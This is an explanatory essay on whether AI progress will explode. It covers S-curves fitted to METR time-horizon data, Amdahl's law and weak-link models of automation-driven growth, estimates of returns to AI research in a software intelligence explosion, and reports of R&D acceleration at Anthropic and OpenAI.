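An exponential that runs into a limit becomes an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. Its equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the growing quantity and K is its ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term is tiny and the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where A is half of K, and then slows. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* makes the strongest version of this argument, that there are no exponentials at all, only S-curves.

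The main evidence in the dispute over AI comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve, which has a constant growth rate, fitted the data substantially better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The best-known record of AI progress therefore showed fast growth, but not the rising growth rate that would suggest an approaching explosion.

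*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-curve to METR's data, with an inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published. It also proposes that a model's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models in 2024. A product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because a new one takes off as the last one flattens. On this view, the exponential would last only as long as researchers kept making breakthroughs that started new curves, and growth would stop once the final curve flattened.

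The single S-curve failed almost immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper came out, and both kept to the exponential trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators*. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of under two hours. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so this one would have levelled off below four hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 12 hours. But Ge and colleagues said they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The new results also don't rule out their idea of stacked S-curves, because it allows for another breakthrough at any time.

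Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They don't dispute the exponential rise, which METR's chart showed through its last entry, Claude Mythos in May 2026. But they found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart.

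Alexander replied to the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but says people are bad at guessing when. Forecasters predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off, but it continued. The United Nations has made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. Someone who expects AI to flatten soon should therefore have a model of what will stop it.

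Without one, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. More exactly, if a trend is T years old, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). He dated the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

This answer depends a lot on when one starts counting. If the relevant trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was only 20 months old in May 2026, and the same formula gives a chance of about 55%. Lindy's law would also have failed badly for world population. By 1960 the hyperbola had lasted for thousands of years, but it couldn't have lasted another 70, because it would have reached infinity first. A trend that is accelerating towards infinity on a fixed date has to break before then, no matter how old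 it is.

Alexander is more convincing when he asks for a model of the limit, because the height of that limit matters most. If it is only a little above today's AI, there will be no superintelligence, but if it is far above human ability, AI could pass us during the steepest part of the curve. The airspeed record followed a series of S-curves, as jets replaced propellers and then reached their own limits. It levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, roughly 80 times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

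## Bottlenecks and why the last tasks to be automated matter most

Explosive growth requires progress that speeds itself up. But gains can also come late when progress is steady, if a job consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. As long as people still do some of the tasks, the whole job has to wait for them.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967, about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share out, so the other parts limit how fast the program can run. If s is the share of the original time that goes on the parts one can speed up, and those parts become k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

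1 / (1 − s + s/k)

The same formula works for people and AI. Suppose a project takes people 1,000 days, one task after another, and AI takes over half of the work. If the AI works ten times as fast as people, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If the AI works instantly, the project still goes only twice as fast, because people need 500 days for the rest. With instant AI the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), so the speedup depends only on the share of the work that people still do.

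| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Days left out of 1,000 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |

Now suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year. After five years, the project goes twice as fast as it did at the start, and after nine years, ten times as fast. In the tenth year, AI takes over the last tenth and the human delay disappears. AI took over the same amount of work every year, but someone who looked only at how long projects took would have seen nine years of moderate gains and then an enormous one.

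Amdahl's law leads to a sudden finish only if the last tasks are not much harder to automate than the earlier ones. If they are, and AI only halves the human share of the work each year, the speed-up doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth, and the human share never reaches zero.

### Weak links

Economists call a task that limits everything else a *weak link*. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold and leaked. No other part of the shuttle could make up for the failed seals. Michael Kremer based his "O-ring" theory of economic development on this idea (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied similar reasoning to AI, suggesting that growth may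 depend less on what we are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. It is high for butter and margarine and zero for left and right shoes. When something gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on it if σ is above 1 and a smaller share if σ is below 1.

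Computers seem to be poor substitutes for the other inputs the economy needs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

When σ is below 1, even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines did certain tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If s is the share of spending that now goes on those tasks, output rises by a factor of

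(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 1/2 the power is 1, which gives Amdahl's law again. At σ = 0.3, the value used in most of the paper, the power is about 0.43, so automating 99% of the economy would raise output by a factor of about 7, instead of the 100 that Amdahl's law gives. At σ = 0.75 the power is 3, and automating just 90% would raise output by a factor of 1,000.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 1/2, an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones considers a more drastic case in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs, output would rise by 19%, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2.

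These gains look so small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed. It leaves out whatever the former office workers would produce in other jobs and any inventions that would come from an unlimited supply of thinking.

Weak links also exist within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today, and they earn more. In his slides of May 1, 2026, Jones says this is because radiologists do more than read scans. Automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the rest of the work becomes more valuable, but automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects for Uber drivers. Someone's pay could therefore keep rising until shortly before a machine takes over their last task.

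### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, studied how much growth has come from automation. Their paper first appeared in January 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a new version on November 23. They warned early on that the numbers might change, and the numbers have since changed. The March 29 version sets out the method and results in detail.

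In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms do each with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Farming, for example, has always required tilling the soil. People once did it by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

Replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti argue that a graduate today, writing without a computer, is probably not much better at essays than a graduate in 1950. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

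They then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023. (Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.) Further improvements in the machines would have made less and less difference, because the tasks that people still did would have limited output.

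The least reliable part of this estimate is the measure of automation, which comes from asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in the whole private sector rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the machines' minimum lead over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the argument for a large loss no longer holds. The choice of σ matters too, since a value of 0.1 lowers the 87% to 57%. In the January version, essentially all the growth disappeared. Handing over new tasks was plausibly important, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

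### Two futures from one model

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in production and research.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving relative to people as they have in the private sector since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, up from about 2% now. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

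In the second case, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have gained on people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinity is a sign that the model no longer applies, but growth is already extraordinary before that point. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. If some essential tasks always need people, growth never explodes and eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

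These dates are better read as time elapsed since the start of a simulation than as forecasts. The second simulation starts in 2020 with 4.2% growth, about twice the usual US rate, and the explosion comes roughly 40 years later.

Jones and Tonetti also tried three endings for the first simulation. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If people keep doing 3% of tasks for ever, growth falls to 0.5%. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth climbs towards 19% a year. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth statistics from that period would not show which one the economy was on.

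The 19% is itself fragile. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, assumed to be 1% a year, and Φ is the strength of the feedback. The model puts Φ at 0.95. If it were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and if it were even slightly above 1, growth would explode. Nobody can measure the feedback accurately enough to tell 0.95 from 1.

So the same work can support opposite headlines. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of the authors' February talk, reports explosive growth "with a 75-year delay" and suggests that humanity may have time to solve its problems first. The second simulation would support a headline about infinite incomes within one working lifetime. The two simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve relative to people.

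Jones's later revisions raised growth in the fast future and hardly changed the slow one. In his May slides, growth in the fast future reaches 13.0% in 2040, up from 9.6% in March. In the slow future, people in 2060 are 15% richer than on the constant path, up from 13%. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes Jones's warning that his essay is "inherently speculative" and will probably be wrong in many ways.

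Even the fast future would not surprise anyone who followed the economic statistics, since growth would be far above normal for decades before the end. But AI's abilities could advance much faster than the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% more reasonable. If they are right, a superintelligence could arrive while the economy was growing quickly but not explosively, and anyone waiting for explosive growth as a warning would get it too late.

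### Will AI automate tasks as slowly as earlier machines did?

According to the authors' figures, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that rate, the share of tasks done by humans halves about every 40 years. This is the gradual version of Amdahl's law, with no sudden finish. The critics mostly doubt that AI will keep to this rate.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that nothing about the January version's model is particularly "AI", and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised its parts. The March version partly answers this by simulating an economy that behaves like the computer industry. But Coey also points out that new ideas in the model improve machines generally, whereas in reality fixing whatever is holding back everything else is very profitable. *Data-Driven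 Automation* (2026) supports this second point. In its model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment goes to the tasks that are lagging for lack of data, and automation keeps rising.

This is a good point about the model, but a weaker one about the historical rate. Fixing bottlenecks was also profitable throughout the twentieth century, so the 1.7% already reflects that incentive.

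Coey also suggests treating AI as a digital worker, which would make more difference. Human labour grows by about 1% a year in the simulations, but the number of digital workers could grow as fast as companies were willing to pay for them. He also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. People can limit that loop too, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that their share of the work caps research capacity even when computing power is unlimited. Coey doesn't build an alternative model and admits that "it takes a model to beat a model". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that one such model, by Davidson and colleagues, allows a growth singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

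Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied to a later draft in July. The draft's fastest simulation had growth of 13% by 2040, and he expects at least 30%. He thinks the old trend stopped being a good guide about ten years ago, when AI systems began to learn things that carry over from one task to another. Combine harvesters didn't help automate typing, so inventors had to automate it separately. A general-purpose system could take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years of each other, which would shorten the wait for the difficult ones. The paper's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely reflect this change.

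McCluskey thinks he and Jones disagree almost entirely about when robots will match a typical worker at general physical labour. He expects this around 2030, and reads the slow simulation as implying the 2040s or later. His date may be too early, judging by Jones's example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a famous race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

### Working around a missing task

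A task can also stop being a weak link without anyone automating it. Electric lamps removed the need to climb ladders and light gas lamps, so no one ever built a machine to do it.

Companies can reorganise work in a similar way. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI is more likely to do a step in a job if it already does the steps next to it. In their theory, a firm may give AI a step that looks better suited to a person, because it fits into a chain of steps that AI does. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show that a firm can do better by automating several tasks together or none of them. A company might then change very little for years while machines steadily improved, and then automate a whole department at once.

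Whether a task is needed also depends on what people want to produce. Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that may need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia and playing professional sport. McCluskey agrees that a few of these might stay human, but says they aren't needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". The growth figures of an economy that serves people include kindergartens, but a complex of automated mines, factories and data centres would not need them. It could grow very fast while the rest of the economy was still short of teachers. McCluskey expects this growth to hit limits too, but from things like energy rather than human labour.

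Supervision may be the hardest human task to design away. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be the cost of having people verify what AI produces. If people insisted on checking everything, output could grow only as fast as they could check it. But checking, unlike a kindergarten teacher's work, is something a company can stop doing, and it would be under pressure to stop if its competitors did.

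### Why harm could come sooner

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms. To make something work, you need every link in the chain, but to break it you may need only one. An AI that was superhuman at nothing except software engineering couldn't run a bank or a virology lab, but a criminal could use it to hack into either. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June 30 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay, according to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来*, its Chinese translation.)

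Attacks have weak links too, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Someone who stole the design of a virus would still have to make and spread it, which takes skilled physical work. Defenders can also use the same AI to find and repair weak points first. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that software can carry out entirely, such as shutting down a payment system. An AI could be capable of these attacks while most of the economy still depended on people and was growing at an ordinary rate.

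## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies could automate their own research well before most other work, because it happens almost entirely on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. A feedback loop could therefore start in AI research while people still do most other jobs.

In this loop, AI does research that leads to better AI, which amounts to a larger research staff. Better chips could also contribute to the loop, but companies take years to design and manufacture them, while better software can run almost immediately on existing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, therefore focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

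The artificial staff could number in the millions. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could in theory do 20 million working days of research every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Even the low estimate is equivalent to two million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands.

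This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) warns that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the software became more efficient.

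### Why the threshold is 1

As Chollet objected, a growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress if discoveries get harder at the same time. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AIs on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

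If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, then two AIs finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four AIs finish the third in even less time. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The *returns to research effort*, r, is the number of times the software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling in efficiency takes exactly twice as much research effort as the last, r equals 1 and progress continues at a steady pace.

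Chan and colleagues derive the same threshold from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they get in one another's way or duplicate work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. For A to keep growing at a constant rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort then comes with λ/β doublings of A, so r = λ/β.

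Once AIs do all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much effort from the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so r and p are both above 1 when λ is larger than β, and both below 1 when λ is smaller.

Eth and Davidson work out what this would mean if software were doubling every month when AI took over all the research. For simplicity, they assume λ is 1. The table gives the length of each doubling in days.

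| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

If r stayed at 3, software would double infinitely many times in about 80 days, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. The top row matters more for the claim that progress will come late and suddenly. Even when r is only 0.7 and each doubling takes longer than the last, software improves about 30-fold in under a year. A burst of progress therefore doesn't require r to be above 1, as long as automation makes research much faster to begin with.

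### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covers three areas of AI research and gives central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest estimate is for language models, the area that matters most here. Its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The other two extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

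λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three areas, so p is 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software now takes to double in training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The estimate of 17 months could be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden arrival of millions of artificial researchers. If the first doubling took a month, as in the table, progress would become ten times faster again in under four months. The estimate could also be too short, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to believe when researchers often duplicate one another's work. If λ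 were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from a wider range of fields, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures do not include, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed. Both also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.

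They lowered their guess because computing power grew rapidly over the period these estimates cover. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the extra chips, or from methods that work well only in very large models. Other errors bias the estimates downward. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also measure the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, although the size of an artificial workforce depends on the computing power needed to run each copy.

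### What could hold the loop back

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but Chan and colleagues list other obstacles that are not.

An AI company needs computing power to run experiments as well as to run AI researchers. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least 1% as large as the best model's training run. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power, but the company also uses it to train more capable models, and the experiments have to grow to match. The number of useful experiments the company can run therefore doesn't increase, however many AI researchers it has. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion would be impossible under these conditions.

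Experiments may not have to grow in this way. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large staff of AIs could also plan experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. These are reasons to expect the limit to loosen, but nobody has measured by how much.

Data could run short too. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by having models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI can change a program and soon find out whether it works better. In biology, feedback often has to come from slow and expensive experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore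 make an AI superhuman at AI research long before it was superhuman at medicine.

Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and the people doing them would then slow the rest of the research. The main evidence that this need not prevent an explosion is the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks. The model treats AI as one field among many in an economy where progress in one field helps others. Chan and colleagues point out that the automation covers hardware research as well as software. This evidence comes only from a model, and there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

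The last obstacle is the time needed to train a leading model, which can be three months or more, however clever its designers are. Developers could improve existing models instead of training new ones, or use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. Eth and Davidson give an example in which software that is 30 times as efficient lets a company train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing. They add that training could eventually take almost no time if each run were somewhat shorter than the last. Ord's theorem implies that endless acceleration would require more than that, but a few much shorter rounds might be enough for a final burst.

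### More kinds of work and cheaper work

The equation for r treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough poor researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

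Tadepalli's model has two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power across more tasks and gains no additional researchers. An explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

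Each kind has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This puts r for efficiency at 1.07, meaning that each doubling of research effort has come with 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no complete public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, since an AI that can do longer tasks can take over more of the work. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of what people still do. Just under half of the growth in time horizons came from better software, and the rest from more computing power. Software alone has therefore doubled the time horizon about once for each doubling of research effort, cutting the human share of the work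 by about 60%. A cut of about a quarter would have been enough to keep people from slowing the loop down. These estimates give a return of 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of them, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover noisy and patchy evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

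In the model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion happened in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

Existing measurements of how fast efficiency grows differ more than tenfold. One study, which tracked the price of getting open models to answer graduate-level science questions, implies growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Another retrained old designs with and without later innovations, and found that nearly all the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on using more computing power, while the part that didn't grew by only about 9% a year. Taken alone, the first figure would put the return on efficiency at about 1.4, and the second at about 0.1. If the number of chips were fixed,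 the lower figure could be the relevant one.

AI companies could narrow this range by measuring how quickly their best models come to need less computing power for the same standard of work, and how much this depends on research effort. Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AIs that do research.

The three models describe different stages and parts of the loop. Eth and Davidson start after AI has taken over all software research, so people can't slow the loop down and only one condition has to be met. Tadepalli asks whether the loop could explode while people still do some of the work. If AI did every task, only his condition on efficiency would matter, and it held in 56% of his simulations. Davidson and his co-authors include better chips and the rest of the economy, which gives the loop more ways to grow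 but makes it depend on slower processes.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which makes an explosion look easier than it would be. It also accounts for the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which makes an explosion look harder. Because the efficiency estimate is so close to 1, correcting either omission could change the answer.

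### What the companies report

AI already does a large share of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To calculate this share, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the time its staff spent on it.

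OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

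People still directed much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also reported that each experimenter was running more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had grown too, so AI may not be the only cause.

The share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of progress. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that this would make researchers more than twice as productive if the code were as good and as concise as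 before, though he acknowledges that others at METR disagree (Kwa, 2026). One reader replied that people may be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Workers' own estimates are not much better. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

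### Has progress already sped up?

The best evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, though the company removed the majority of the most informative evidence from the published version. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

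METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI, the best score on a similar index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models. So a single new method might explain another doubling in the rate of progress. METR considered this possibility, as well as hiring and new data. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks such causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

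In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave this very little weight, but it could be true of parts of the staff's work. By Amdahl's law, doing the tasks that take up 55% of their time 12 times as fast would about double their overall speed.

People disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic once estimated that it would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about fivefold. METR's findings support the lower figure, because progress has apparently doubled while the staff claim only a 12-fold gain, and even that is probably an exaggeration.

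Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. On November 9, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet this threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

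Doubling the pace of research does not by itself start an explosion. Anthropic's computing power is still growing and people still direct the research, so the loop has not yet been tested on software alone. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automation were still below the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, AI that can improve itself without people is less than a year away.

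There is also evidence against such a short wait. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when given real tasks from its staff's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30 that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

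He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This wait would make a three-month round of improvement about 15% longer, but if rounds shrank to two weeks, it would double their length.

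## Why steady improvement can look like a jump

Using tests that can detect small gains, METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Most people judge progress more crudely, by whether an AI can do a whole job. An AI can go from being unable to do a job to doing all of it within a year or two, even if it improves at a steady pace.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^100.

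| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | 23 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Going from 97% to 99.9% accuracy makes mistakes 30 times rarer, even though the change sounds small. A job that the AI nearly always failed becomes one it usually finishes.

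Now suppose that the rate of mistakes halves every year, starting at 8% per step. The AI's success rate on the 100-step task is 0.02% at the start and then 2%, 13%, 37% and 61% over the next four years. Someone who tried it on that task in the first year or so would reasonably have given up on it. If they had been giving it ten-step tasks instead, they would have seen it succeed 43% of the time from the beginning, and the later improvement would not have seemed sudden.

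Real tasks are often more forgiving, because whoever does them can catch and fix mistakes. This can make progress more abrupt. If an AI that gets each step right 97% of the time learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate on the 100 steps would rise from 5% to 74%.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, just as a task with several steps succeeds only if every step does. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jump became a gradual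 improvement.

Scoring does not explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain level of quality, then began to improve. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Besides, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Nobody wants a bank transfer with most of the digits right.

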